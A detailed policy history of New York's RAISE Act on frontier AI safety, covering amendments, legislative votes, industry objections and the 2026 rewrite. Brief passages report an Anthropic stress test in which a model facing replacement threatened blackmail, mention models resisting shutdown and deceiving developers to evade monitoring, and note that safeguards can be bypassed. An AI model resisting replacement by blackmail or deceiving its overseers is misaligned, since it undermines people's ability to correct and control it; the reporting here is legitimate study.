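| The $5 million threshold | Part of the test for a large developer | Part of the definition of a distilled frontier model |
| Crimes by a model that count towards critical harm | Those with limited human intervention | Those with no meaningful human intervention |
| Developer's actions that can lead to critical harm | Creation, use, storage or release of a model | Use, storage or release of a model |
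| Connection to New York | No clause | The model must be developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state |

The audit and the employee protections mattered because they could have exposed a company that ignored its own safety plan. When Labenz introduced the bill on The Cognitive Revolution in the spring, he described them as the way to ensure that companies followed their plans and to alert the public if they did not. Without them, the attorney general would depend mainly on what the companies supplied and would be much less likely to catch a developer that quietly skipped a test.

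Losing the employee protections did less damage than it might have because New York already had a general whistleblower law. Since 2022 that law has protected current and former employees, and many contractors, who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. An engineer who warned that a model was about to help someone make a weapon would probably be protected. One who warned that the company was taking an unreasonable risk of a distant disaster might not be, because a court could find the danger too vague. The bill as introduced would have covered the second engineer, as well as unpaid advisers.

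No general law could replace the audit, because none required an outsider to check whether an AI developer had followed its safety plan.

Bores discussed the cuts on a public radio program on 24 June. The program's listing, Capitol Pressroom's *Legislature wants safeguards on cutting-edge AI research* (2025), described the measure as "curtailed during the amendment process". The legislature's records show when each printing appeared but not who asked for the changes. Bores and Gounardes made them while the bill was in the Codes Committee and three days before the vote, so they were probably among the concessions needed to bring it to the floor. Bores said the companies had pushed back in private. An outside audit is an obvious target for such pressure because it costs money every year and gives an outsider access to the company. There was also a reasonable technical objection to the audit,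 since nobody had yet agreed on standards for the auditor to apply.

The change to penalties helped the largest companies most. June's fixed limits were lower than March's percentage limits for developers that had spent more than $200 million on compute for frontier models, and higher for those that had spent less. For a company that had spent $1 billion, the maximum fine fell by four-fifths. Fixed limits were simpler to enforce because the state no longer had to determine a company's compute spending to calculate a fine, but they would matter less to a company as its budget grew.

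Moving the $5 million threshold made the bill match the description Bores had given in the spring. A large laboratory no longer had duties for its cheaper distilled models, which removed part of the bill's answer to Governor Newsom's objection about small models.

Removing the word "creation" may have mattered for accidents during training. The introduced text, as published by the New York State Senate, covered harm caused by a developer's creation of a model. Under the passed text, a company whose model caused harm before training was complete could argue that it had not yet used, stored or released anything.

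The bill still banned deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk, a stronger legal requirement than the companies' voluntary commitments had imposed. *AI Safety Newsletter #57*, from the research and advocacy group Center for AI Safety, said the RAISE Act would be the most significant state AI law in the country if Hochul signed it.

### The Senate vote

The Senate passed the bill without debate on 12 June. The official transcript, the New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025), records 58 votes in favor and one against, from Jeremy Cooney, a Rochester Democrat, who did not explain his vote.

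*RTFB the RAISE Act* reports that Democrats voted 37 to 1 for the bill. Cooney cast the only vote against it, so all 21 Republicans who voted must have supported it.

Gounardes spoke for about two minutes to explain his vote. He told senators that he meant "the most expensive technology being created right now", not the chatbots they might use to answer a question. He cited a New York Times article from the previous week by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and said Amodei wanted the government to require safety plans and to help companies prepare a "pull-the-plug contingency plan". He said the RAISE Act did this.

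Amodei's article had called for a national law requiring developers to publish how they test their models and reduce the risks, and had argued against the ten-year ban on state laws. It did not ask for a way to shut models down, and the bill contained no kill switch, as the National Law Review pointed out. Gounardes also told the Senate that the technology was already "fully capable" of creating chemical and biological weapons. His press release that day was more careful, repeating the OpenAI finding about experts and novices that he and Bores had cited in May.

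None of this affected the result, because no senator challenged him. The Senate passed the RAISE Act by 58 to 1, the same vote as on the three bills just before it, which allowed the Nassau County assessor to accept applications for property tax exemptions. At least a dozen bills passed by the same vote that day.

Republicans did oppose some bills. Eighteen senators voted against a study of closing power plants in Brooklyn, and nine voted against Gonzalez's New York AI Act, which aimed to prevent discrimination by automated systems. A senator who wants to debate a bill can ask the chamber to lay it aside. Andrew Lanza, a Staten Island Republican, did this earlier in the session to another Gounardes bill, S6954, the Senate version of a bill by Bores on recording the origin of AI-made images, but nobody did it to the RAISE Act.

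### The Assembly debate

Bores faced much closer questioning in the Assembly, where he defended the bill for about ninety minutes. Most of the questions came from Republicans, and many showed how unfamiliar the bill's subject was to members.

Brian Maher, from the Hudson Valley, asked whether someone who used an Excel spreadsheet to sort 500 companies by name could face penalties, since an alphabetical list might put some ethnic groups last. Bores gave four reasons why not. The bill created no new right for individuals to sue, Excel's sorting was not AI under the bill's definition, a spreadsheet came nowhere near 10^26 operations and $100 million, and the bill had no clauses on discrimination, which he called a real problem that belonged in other bills. He correctly described 10^26 as a number of operations, having called it a number of parameters in the spring.

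Jake Blumencranz, of Long Island, said that if an AI system brought down a plane with 87 passengers, the crash would not meet the threshold for critical harm, but one that killed 110 people would. He called the number "a little arbitrary". Bores replied that "any time you choose any number, right, you're making a choice", and that existing law already dealt with liability after a crash. The threshold determined which extreme cases companies had to plan for.

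That answer works for the safety plan, because a test that might prevent 110 deaths would usually prevent 87 as well. It works less well for enforcement, where a company could argue that it had risked only an accident just under the threshold. The bill also left out ordinary accidents, so a crash caused by a software failure would not count at either number.

Daniel Norber, also of Long Island, worried that the bill would frighten people by suggesting that New York needed protection from biological warfare, and asked whether existing federal agencies could regulate AI instead. Bores said that was a question for whichever party controlled those agencies. Mary Beth Walsh, from the Capital Region, asked whether a federal law would be better, and Bores said it would. She also asked whether the bill would help or harm AI development in New York. He thought it would help, by protecting companies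 from their own mistakes.

Two Brooklyn Republicans doubted that the danger was real. Lester Chang said he could see AI in marketing, fashion and animation, and saw a risk of scams and theft, but "I don't see deaths". Bores answered that he was more concerned about terrorists using biological weapons. Michael Novakhov asked which problems the bill was meant to prevent, and Bores again mentioned biological weapons, along with models that resisted being shut down and blackmailed their developers.

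He was probably referring to a test that Anthropic had published three weeks earlier. The company gave its model access to a fictional firm's emails, which showed that an engineer was about to replace the model and was having an affair. In most runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair. The researchers had designed the story to leave the model few other options, so the test showed that a model could choose blackmail under pressure but gave no evidence that models were blackmailing real people.

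Bores also said several times that an opponent's memo had estimated a company would need one full-time employee to comply. The estimate apparently came from Will Rinehart, an analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, rather than from a company that would have to comply.

The Assembly passed the Senate's printing of the bill, rather than Bores's own, by 119 to 22. *RTFB the RAISE Act* gives the party split as 95 to 0 among Democrats and 24 to 22 among Republicans. The questions suggest that some Republicans opposed it because they were concerned about the burden on business, preferred a federal law or did not believe that AI could cause deaths on the scale the bill described.

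### Public opinion

Announcing the bill's passage, Bores said New York would be the first government in the country to do what "Americans have been screaming for" (MLex, *New York lawmakers announce passage of frontier AI safety bill*, 2025). He later told Gioino that 80 percent of Americans, across both parties, wanted more regulation of AI.

The best match for that figure is a Gallup survey of more than 3,000 adults in April and May 2025, sponsored by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group that studies competition with China. It asked people to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose keeping the rules, and about one in ten chose faster development. Because the choice was between keeping rules and reducing them, the result does not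 show that 80 percent wanted new ones.

In August 2024, Pew Research Center asked more than 5,000 adults whether they were more concerned that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Fifty-eight percent said not far enough and 21 percent said too far. In February and March 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done too much or too little to regulate AI. Sixty-five percent said too little, including 77 percent of Democrats, 72 percent of independents and 53 percent of Republicans.

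All three surveys found a clear majority for regulation, but "screaming" is too strong. People can tell a pollster they favor a rule and still give it no weight when they vote, and Bores had doubted that AI would rank high among his constituents' concerns. The surveys were national, and none asked about the RAISE Act. Still, a legislator could reasonably infer that voting for it was safe, and a Republican in a competitive district could see that many Republican voters would not mind.

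### Expertise and deference

The bill passed by large majorities, but the voting pattern does not suggest that Bores's expertise won many votes on the floor. The bill did best in the Senate, where no Republican voted against it, even though Bores could not speak there and his co-sponsor misdescribed it. In the Assembly, where he answered every question, nearly half the Republicans who voted opposed it. This does not mean that he argued badly, since members usually decide beforehand and may have done so here.

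The RAISE Act needed 76 votes to pass the Assembly, where Democrats held 103 of the 150 seats, and the 95 Democrats who voted for it could have passed it without Republican votes. Members of the majority rarely vote against a colleague's bill once their leaders have brought it to the floor. Many had hundreds of other bills to consider that week and no reason to study this one closely.

Getting a bill to the floor was harder, and Bores's expertise was not enough there either. *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul’s signature* describes several AI bills that came close to passing before the legislature adjourned in the early hours of 18 June. One of them, the image bill that Lanza had laid aside, passed the Senate but died in the Assembly, Bores's own house, although he knew the technology it covered at least as well as he knew frontier models.

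Bores's knowledge probably mattered more to the bill's scope, which he settled before the votes. The RAISE Act applied to perhaps ten companies, none of them a local employer that might complain to its senator. Gonzalez's New York AI Act was much broader, covering decisions that ordinary businesses make about people, and it lost nine Republican votes on the same afternoon. It also failed in the Assembly.

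## Technical objections to the bill and how Bores answered them, 2025

After both houses passed the RAISE Act, its opponents turned to Governor Hochul, who could still veto it or ask for changes. Many of their arguments were technical, and they had already made some of them to the legislature. They said the bill measured the wrong quantity, relied on a standard nobody could test and would burden companies it was supposed to spare. These arguments drew on an older charge that state legislators did not understand what they were regulating.

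### Who made the charge

In 2024, Tech:NYC cited the kill switch in SB 1047 as proof that regulators misunderstood the technology. That charge was harder to make against Bores, who had a computer science degree, and in 2025 critics mostly focused on the bill's text. The AI Alliance (2025), a group of technology companies and universities that promotes open-source AI, came closest to repeating the charge. Two days before the vote, it told the leaders of both houses that "most experts know" why the bill's measure of risk was poor. On a later campaign page, it called the bill "fundamentally at odds with technology". Rinehart, of the American Enterprise Institute, wrote that the bill risked "turning a technical challenge into a bureaucratic burden".

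The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz worked partly through the American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI start-ups and investors that it backs. In a memo quoted by City & State (2025), the network told legislators that the RAISE Act and other AI bills "go far beyond targeted oversight". By October it had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in New York that year and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising, according to Transformer. Its Google advertisements about the RAISE Act had appeared more than six million times. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told Hochul that the bill lacked a clear policy rationale. The National Law Review reported that Tech:NYC urged a veto, though Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* later cited sources who said the group preferred some of the bill's language to California's.

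Criticism from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more awkward for Bores because Anthropic had warned about dangerous models as strongly as any company. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reported in June that Clark found some key definitions too broad or unclear and saw "a real risk to smaller companies". Bores replied that much of this was misleading and that Anthropic's usual urgency about public safety seemed to be missing.

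In a July statement on the New York State Senate's site, the sponsors accused technology companies and investors of a "disinformation campaign". Bores also cited his background in answering critics. When a super PAC singled him out in November, he wrote that if the industry was scared of "people who understand their business", it was "telling on themselves", Common Dreams reported. Shaunna Thomas, a co-founder of the advocacy group Guardrails Alliance, similarly told The American Prospect that he could base rules on knowledge of the technology.

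The charge was fair for many of his colleagues. One member had asked in the Assembly debate whether sorting a spreadsheet could lead to penalties, and Bores's co-sponsor had told the Senate about a shutdown plan that the bill did not contain. But legislators vote on bills they did not write and often do not fully understand, whether the subject is drugs, bridges or AI. Whether this bill made technical sense depends on the particular objections.

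### Compute as a stand-in for risk

The AI Alliance's main technical objection was that the number of operations used in training is arbitrary and a "bad proxy for actual risk", because smaller, more efficient models already competed with the largest ones. The group concluded that the bill was obsolete before it was put to a vote.

Bores had conceded most of this to The Cognitive Revolution in the spring and offered to adopt a better definition, but the AI Alliance's letter did not propose one.

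The bill's compute threshold determines which companies must check their models for danger, not which models are dangerous. If it covers a harmless model, a very rich company has to do some extra paperwork and testing. Missing a dangerous model is much worse, because nobody then has to test it. The objection therefore matters most for models below the threshold.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who supported the bill, went through the passed text clause by clause in *RTFB*. Citing estimates by the research group Epoch AI, he concluded that the only existing model trained with more than 10^26 operations was probably Grok 3, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Developers rarely publish their figures, so the estimate could be wrong about a model or two. If it was right, xAI was the only company that met the test for a large developer when the bill passed in June 2025. Bores had guessed in May that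 the number of such companies was in single digits or perhaps just into double digits. His guess was reasonable for the number that would soon qualify, because training runs were growing quickly, but it was probably too high for the number that already did.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *RTFB* pointed out a related gap, that cheaper hardware would make it easier to stay under the $100 million threshold.

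The AI Alliance was right that the compute threshold was a crude measure and would become outdated. Bores knew this and had closed one gap with the distillation clause. The whole field lacked a better measure, and Phillips-Robins and Singer note that the enacted law still uses 10^26. But the threshold covered only one company in June 2025, which is hard to reconcile with opponents' other claim that the bill would crush start-ups.

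### Distillation, fine-tuning and start-ups

Labenz expected the distillation clause to be among the most contested parts of the bill. Start-ups routinely fine-tune finished models by training them a little further on examples from their own field, and he asked whether this would bring them under the bill. Bores replied that the clause did not cover ordinary changes made after training, only the use of a frontier model to train a smaller one with similarly strong and broad performance.

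The two techniques do overlap. A start-up might pay for 50,000 sample answers from a frontier model and use them to fine-tune a small open-weight model that handles insurance claims. This meets the first part of the definition, which is using a larger model's output to train a smaller one. But the new model must also have "similar or equivalent capabilities", and one that is good only at insurance claims does not. Even if the copy were broadly capable, the start-up might spend only a few thousand dollars on computing, far below the thresholds of $5 million and $100 million. When Labenz suggested that he could distill all he wanted below those amounts, Bores said that was correct.

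This is the clearest case of Bores's knowledge answering an objection. He had separated two techniques that people often confuse, and had added minimum spending thresholds in case a court confused them anyway. Mowshowitz asked o3-pro, an OpenAI model, how many distillations had cost more than $5 million and performed as well as the models they were distilled from, and the answer was probably none. That is weak evidence, since a chatbot has no access to the companies' accounts, but it fits the usual reason for distilling a model, which is to save money.

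The bill placed duties only on the largest firms, but opponents continued to describe it as applying to small companies. Brianna January of the Chamber of Progress called it "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups", according to Mowshowitz. The Chamber had also signed R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a joint letter by trade groups and think tanks that put the number of AI start-ups in the state at more than 2,000. Marc Alessi, in *New York needs balance in AI*, wrote that the bill would force new liabilities on start-ups and new costs on small and medium-sized businesses that use AI. The American Innovators Network's *Protect New York's Tech Economy* warned of "crushing costs on startups" and a market handed to the largest firms.

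The Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze?* objected that the bill placed obligations "solely on developers" of frontier models and neglected everyone else who builds or sells AI products. This description of the bill was accurate and contradicts Alessi's.

Clark's point about smaller companies was better founded, if he meant the smaller companies among those covered. Transformer noted that the bill could cover a firm with no revenue, such as Safe Superintelligence, the research company of the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, if it spent enough on training. A company that had just passed $100 million in training spending would face a maximum fine of about a tenth of that amount for a first violation and three-tenths for a later one. The same fines would matter little to Google. Clark also worried that the state could impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor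 technical violations, and that a developer might get no chance to fix a faulty plan first. Bores answered that courts reserve maximum fines for severe violations, and that a right to fix problems before any penalty would make enforcement ineffective. His first answer describes normal practice, but the bill's text does not include that limit. His second is a judgment about how companies behave, and his engineering background gives him no special authority on that question.

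### Open weights

Neither side disputed that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights. The AI Alliance argued that the bill therefore required the impossible, and predicted a "de facto ban" on releasing large open models in New York. It wrote that providers would forbid New York companies to use their free models, so those companies would have to pay for alternatives or use older models. This was a more serious version of the start-up argument, because a company with no duties under the bill could still lose a model it depends on. Investors in New York start-ups made a similar complaint about open source in a letter that Empire Report published as *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation*.

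The R Street Institute's coalition compared the bill to holding a car manufacturer responsible for every accident on the road. The passed text was much narrower. Harm that a person caused by using a model counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable result of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented it through a different design, better security or safety protocols. American courts have judged car makers in much the same way since the late 1960s, holding that a manufacturer is not liable for every crash but can be liable for a design that makes a foreseeable crash worse. The AI Alliance called such concepts untested. They are among the oldest in accident law, though no court had applied them to published model weights.

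The third condition could still have hurt open releases, because a state lawyer could argue that keeping the weights private was a reasonable alternative that would have prevented the harm.

Bores told Labenz that the bill was neutral between open and closed models. Labenz agreed that the wording was neutral but said the effect would not be. Suppose two companies train identical models that can provide a good deal of information about dangerous viruses. The first sells access through its own servers, where it can filter questions, check who its customers are and cut off anyone suspicious. The second publishes the weights and can rely only on the model's tendency to refuse, which a user can remove. Under the same test of reasonable risk, the first company may pass while the second fails.

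Bores replied that a rule based on risk should take this difference into account. He found it "kind of bizarre" that companies wanted every AI system judged in context but wanted that context ignored when the weights were open. He also asked whether there was any capability, such as a reliable recipe for a powerful biological weapon, that nobody should publish. He argued that anyone who said yes had accepted a limit, and that under the bill each company would state its own.

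That is a good answer to people who oppose all limits, but it does not help a company decide about a particular model. Labenz guessed that in 2026 Meta would have trained the next version of Llama, its open-weight model, and would be unable to show that releasing it was safe, so it would have to solve hard technical problems or keep the weights to itself. Bores did not dispute the forecast. He said a company would reach that decision even without the law, whose fines were only in the eight figures, and that the legislature could change the law if it started to shut down open development.

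Knowing how models work helps a legislator understand the problem, but it doesn't settle how much a published model would add to someone's ability to kill a hundred people, or how much research and competition the state should give up to reduce that chance. The first question requires a forecast on which experts disagree, and the second depends on values, so Bores and the AI Alliance could have agreed on every technical fact and still wanted different laws.

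### Reporting autonomous behavior

The passed text kept the four kinds of safety incident from March and added known cases of critical harm. Its structure was

incident = known critical harm, or (one of the four events, and demonstrable evidence of increased risk of critical harm).

Critics often overlooked the condition that applied to every event on the list, as Labenz did in the podcast until Bores pointed it out. Clark raised the objection again in June, calling the definition extremely broad and the 72-hour deadline very short. He feared that needless reports would distract companies from real emergencies.

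Bores replied that New York already gave financial firms 72 hours to report cyber incidents, and that a short first notice was enough. The bill required the date, the reason the event qualified and a short, plain statement of what had happened. Mowshowitz wrote a two-sentence sample notice to show how little this involved. It reported unauthorized access to a model on a certain day and said the company was now more worried about further access.

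The condition deals with the coding assistant that edits the wrong database, but it works less well for the third event on the list, the critical failure of a technical control. Testers regularly find wordings that get past a model's safeguards. If the safeguard is the main thing preventing the model from helping with a biological weapon, each such discovery is arguably evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, and a company might find several in a month. Whether each would be a "critical" failure is unclear. Clark's concern about over-reporting was therefore reasonable, though the extra reports would probably not have come from the autonomy provision. Most of the burden of those reports would have fallen on the state employees who had to read them, and little on the companies.

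Clark also had some reason to call the definitions unclear. Bores had told Labenz that "deploying" a model included a company's own use of it, but Mowshowitz, who had read the bill closely and liked it, took the word to mean giving access to someone outside the company.

### Testing for an unreasonable risk

The bill banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but tests can underestimate what a model can do. A model that fails a dangerous task, such as planning the production of a toxin, may be unable to do it, or the evaluators may have phrased the request badly, not given it the right software tools or run into its training to refuse. Someone with better tools may later succeed. A failed test therefore gives only a minimum for what the model can do, while the ban was concerned with the maximum. Labenz, who had built AI systems himself, said that testers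 always add the caveat that better tools might have got more out of the model.

Repeating the test helps less than one might expect. If a model has a probability p of giving dangerous help on each attempt, the probability that it never does so in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. A developer that sees no failures and wants to be 95 percent sure that p is below some value needs

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 / p.

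Ruling out a failure rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 attempts without a failure. The result applies only to attempts like those in the test, and a determined attacker will try other kinds.

Bores replied with the reasonable-person standard, a legal answer that did not visibly draw on his technical training. The standard does address the word "untestable", because a court doesn't need a proven probability to decide whether a company tried hard enough. The court can ask whether the testers used good tools and included experts in the relevant science, and whether managers ignored a bad result. But the bill's ban was worded in terms of the risk, so a company that had tested well and acted on the results still could not be certain that it was safe from a lawsuit.

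In a related objection, Rinehart asked why a company should have to meet a separate test of reasonableness if an outside auditor had certified that it followed its safety plan. A company can follow its plan and the plan can still be inadequate, just as a restaurant can follow an inadequate cleaning schedule. Rinehart made a stronger argument when he wrote that training a model to behave well does little to stop malicious users, and that leading companies were relying more on filters and monitoring outside the model. The bill allowed for this, since a safety plan could include those protections. But his point makes open weights harder to defend, because the person who downloads a model decides whether to run the filters.

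Even Ranjit Singh of Data & Society, a research institute, who was friendly to the bill, told Transformer that a lot would depend on how the attorney general chose to interpret "reasonable". Of the technical complaints, the governor was most receptive to the one about vagueness. In her December approval message, quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), she wrote that the bill as drafted imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

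### What compliance would cost

Rinehart produced the only estimate of compliance costs that both sides used. He gave the text of the RAISE Act to several leading language models and asked each how many hours a frontier company would need to comply. The answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year, which he described as effectively one full-time employee, and from 280 to 1,600 hours for later years.

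At 2,000 working hours a year, the first-year range equals half to 1.4 full-time jobs. If specialists did all the work at $300 an hour, it would cost between about $320,000 and $840,000, less than 1 percent of the $100 million a company had to spend on training before the bill applied to it.

The method deserves little confidence. Rinehart had tried it before on three other AI bills and found that the models' figures were often close to the official estimates, with higher costs in later years. But official estimates are forecasts too, so this agreement does not show that the models' figures were accurate. His description of the bill also included yearly audits, employee protections and penalties based on compute costs, which the sponsors had removed two days before his article appeared. On those points his figures were too high for the bill that passed. They may be too low in another respect,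 because hours of staff work probably do not include the largest possible cost, the sales a company would lose if a product were delayed.

Rinehart thought the spread between the models' estimates showed how unpredictable the burden was. In the Assembly, Bores quoted a single figure, one employee, which suited his argument. He had good reason to believe that the burden was small, but no company that would have had to comply had published its own figure. As a former machine learning student, Bores was well placed to know the limits of a chatbot's estimate.

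### The AI Alliance's advertisements

The AI Alliance campaigned against the bill again in the autumn, while Hochul was deciding whether to sign it. According to *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025), which Hayden Field wrote for The Verge after Hochul had signed, the group began running advertisements on Meta's platforms on 23 November. The group probably spent between $17,000 and $25,000, and the advertisements may have reached more than two million people. Titled "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth", they told readers that the bill would slow an industry that supported 400,000 high-tech jobs.

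The group's members include Meta, IBM, Intel, Oracle and Hugging Face, as well as New York University, Carnegie Mellon and Cornell, where Bores had studied and served as a trustee. Field asked the American universities on her list whether they knew about the campaign. Only Northeastern replied, and it had offered no comment by the time she published. A university's membership does not show that it approved the advertisements or knew about them. The bill also exempted universities doing academic research.

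The advertisements left out the technical arguments, which the AI Alliance had put on its campaign page. The table compares four of the page's claims with the bill's text.

| AI Alliance's claim | The text |
|---|---|
| Developers have duties if they spend more than $5 million on a frontier model or a distilled one | They must also have spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models |
| There is no exception for research and development, or for internal use | Developing and testing a model is exempt, but other internal use is not |
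| Developers must monitor released models and report unauthorized use within 72 hours | No clause requires monitoring, and a developer reports an incident it learns of only if it shows an increased risk of critical harm |
| Foreign developers are out of scope | Any large developer is in scope if its model is developed, deployed or operating in New York |

The first claim is the most misleading because it presents a rule for a handful of companies as one for dozens. The page also called the bill far more onerous than any established framework, although the European Union's rules had a lower compute threshold and its code of practice normally called for outside evaluators. The page was right that a cheap foreign model could escape the bill however capable it was, and that developers of open-weight models could not control what other people did with them.

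Nobody knows how much the advertisements contributed to the changes Hochul obtained. Their budget was tiny for political advertising, and much larger interests were lobbying her directly.

### Bores's own mistakes, and what he left to others

Bores also got technical points wrong. His slip in the podcast about 10^26 "parameters" was harmless in itself, but an opponent could have quoted it to show that legislators did not know what they were counting.

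He was more careless about facts that nobody outside the companies could check. He told Labenz that o1 "wasn't 10^26". OpenAI had not published the number, though Epoch's estimates suggest that he was probably right. He also said that DeepSeek's V3 "was trained on" o1. OpenAI had made a broader accusation against DeepSeek and had not shown publicly that o1 was the source. The model is unlikely to have been V3's main source, because OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full version that December, the same month DeepSeek published V3. DeepSeek later wrote that it had trained V3 on web pages, many of which contained text generated by OpenAI's models, and denied copying on purpose.

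His legal conclusion that the bill would not have covered V3 holds either way. V3 uses about 37 billion of its weights for each word fragment and was trained on 14.8 trillion fragments, so by the usual rule of thumb its training took about 3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the bill's threshold of 10^26. The bill could have covered V3 only as a distillation of a frontier model, and if no OpenAI model of 2024 had passed the threshold, V3 would not have qualified that way either.

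Bores was more careful when Labenz asked him to apply the bill to a real case. Labenz recalled that Microsoft had tried out its Bing chatbot in India and a few other countries before the main launch, without the safety review that it and OpenAI had agreed on. Users there reported its alarming behavior on a forum, but the companies missed the reports. Labenz asked whether a launch like that would be a safety incident if the model were more powerful, and Bores said it might be. He said he had a deep background for a legislator, but "I don't claim to be the foremost safety researcher", and he wanted to defer to the people who did the work every day. He tentatively suggested that a company had probably not created a real risk if it had switched a feature on briefly, watched everything people did with it and switched it off again.

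The bill left the choice of tests to the developers. But most people who test models every day work for those developers or need their permission. Labenz told Bores that he knew several of the independent groups that test frontier models. He thought they were sincere but very cautious about what they said in public, because a company that took offense could end their access. Bores had the same worry about the bill's outside audits, which he and Gounardes cut within weeks.

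## The law signed in December 2025

Governor Hochul signed the bill as passed on 19 December 2025, on the sponsors' promise to change it, and by the end of March an amendment had repealed nearly all of that text. Gounardes introduced the Senate's version of the changes on 8 January 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the article that the June bill had created and replaces it with a new one of the same name. The Assembly passed it on 11 March and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The original duties had nominally begun around 19 March, so they applied for about a week before the new act moved the start date to 1 January 2027.

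### The governor's rewrite

In the second week of December, Hochul's office sent legislators a draft that replaced the bill's entire text with that of SB 53, California's law, almost word for word. Sources who had read the draft described it to The American Prospect and Transformer, and one summed up the governor's message as "Take it or leave it." Legislative leaders refused to accept a copy of California's law, and a veto looked likely, according to City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025). In the last days before the deadline, the two sides agreed on the governor's text with additions. The sponsors won back the 72-hour limit for reporting incidents and got a new state office and firmer wording for the safety plan. They failed to restore the test based on computing costs and the ban on releasing unsafe models, according to City & State's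 *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

In her approval memo, Hochul objected that the bill was not specific enough. In public she stressed uniformity, and Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) quoted her on "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". Phillips-Robins and Singer thought she probably saw California's approach as less likely to provoke the industry. Leading the Future, the super PAC funded by AI investors, had just released an advertisement attacking Bores and the RAISE Act, and the "gut reaction" of one of Transformer's sources was that it had scared her. Bores had recently held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for Hochul's campaign. Her spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, replied that donations had no impact on government decisions and that the governor judged every bill on its merits.

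### What New York copied and what it added

The enacted text follows SB 53 closely, down to including wildfire forecasting in its list of AI's benefits for New Yorkers. The table compares the enacted text with the version the legislature passed. The last column draws on Phillips-Robins and Singer, City & State, Transformer and the sponsors' announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025).

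| Rule | Passed text | Enacted text | Compared with SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Developers that have spent more than $100 million on training frontier models | Developers of a model above 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million the year before | Same |
| Models distilled from a frontier model | Covered if training cost more than $5 million | Covered only if their own training passes 10^26 operations | Same |
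| Release at an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban | Same |
| Safety plan | Describe protections, and tests in detail | Describe in detail how the company handles ten subjects, and follow the plan | Copied, with firmer wording |
| Size of a catastrophe | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Same |
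| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | Stricter, since SB 53 allows 15 days |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Higher for repeat violations |
| Who receives reports | The attorney general and the state's homeland security division | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Goes further, since California relied on existing agencies |
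| Start | Ninety days after signature | 1 January 2027 | A year later |

The enacted text has two tiers of developer. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". It must report serious incidents and publish a short report with each new model, stating details such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions. A company that also passes the revenue test, counting its affiliates, is a "large frontier developer" and must write a safety plan too. The attorney general can seek fines only from large frontier developers. A laboratory with no revenue that spent $300 million on one model above the compute threshold would have had every duty under the passed text. Under the enacted text, it only has to report incidents and publish the short reports, and it cannot be fined for failing to do so.

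City & State wrote that a revenue test also tends to spare Chinese developers, which generally earn less. That is probably true of a firm like DeepSeek, but it is not true of Alibaba, which trains some of China's leading models and has revenue far above $500 million.

In other ways the new test is wider. The enacted text has no cost test, so a model can no longer fall outside the law because chips get cheaper, and a rich company that passes 10^26 operations for $60 million has all the duties. The count also includes operations used in later training of the same model, whereas the passed text measured cost only for the final training run. Start-ups that fine-tune someone else's model are still not covered, because a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or plans to use, more than 10^26 operations.

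The safety plan, now called a "frontier AI framework", must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, protects unreleased weights, responds to incidents and manages risks from its own use of a model. Hochul's draft asked companies to describe how they "approach" these subjects. The sponsors got "approach" changed to "handle" and added the words "in detail". Under the draft, a company could have written simply that it approaches biological risk by consulting experts. The enacted wording gives the state grounds to ask which experts, at what stage, and what happens if they find a problem. The detail matters because breaking the plan is itself a violation, but that rule also gives companies a reason to promise little, and the enacted text sets no minimum for what a plan must achieve.

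### Seventy-two hours, for fewer events

The sponsors presented the reporting deadline as one of their main gains over California. A developer must also report once it has a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The clause that sets when the deadline starts to run is almost identical in the passed and signed texts, although City & State reported that the passed text had gone a little further, requiring a report when a company believed a threat was imminent. The definition of an incident changed much more.

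The bill the legislature passed required a company to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The signed law requires a report only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury, and the same condition applies to losing control of a model. Bores had told Labenz in the spring that China stealing a company's code would be an incident, but under the signed law it would count only if someone were killed or injured as a result.

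Even if no one is injured, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, when the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke such behavior are exempt, so Anthropic's blackmail experiment, which Bores apparently had in mind during the Assembly debate, would not have to be reported. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

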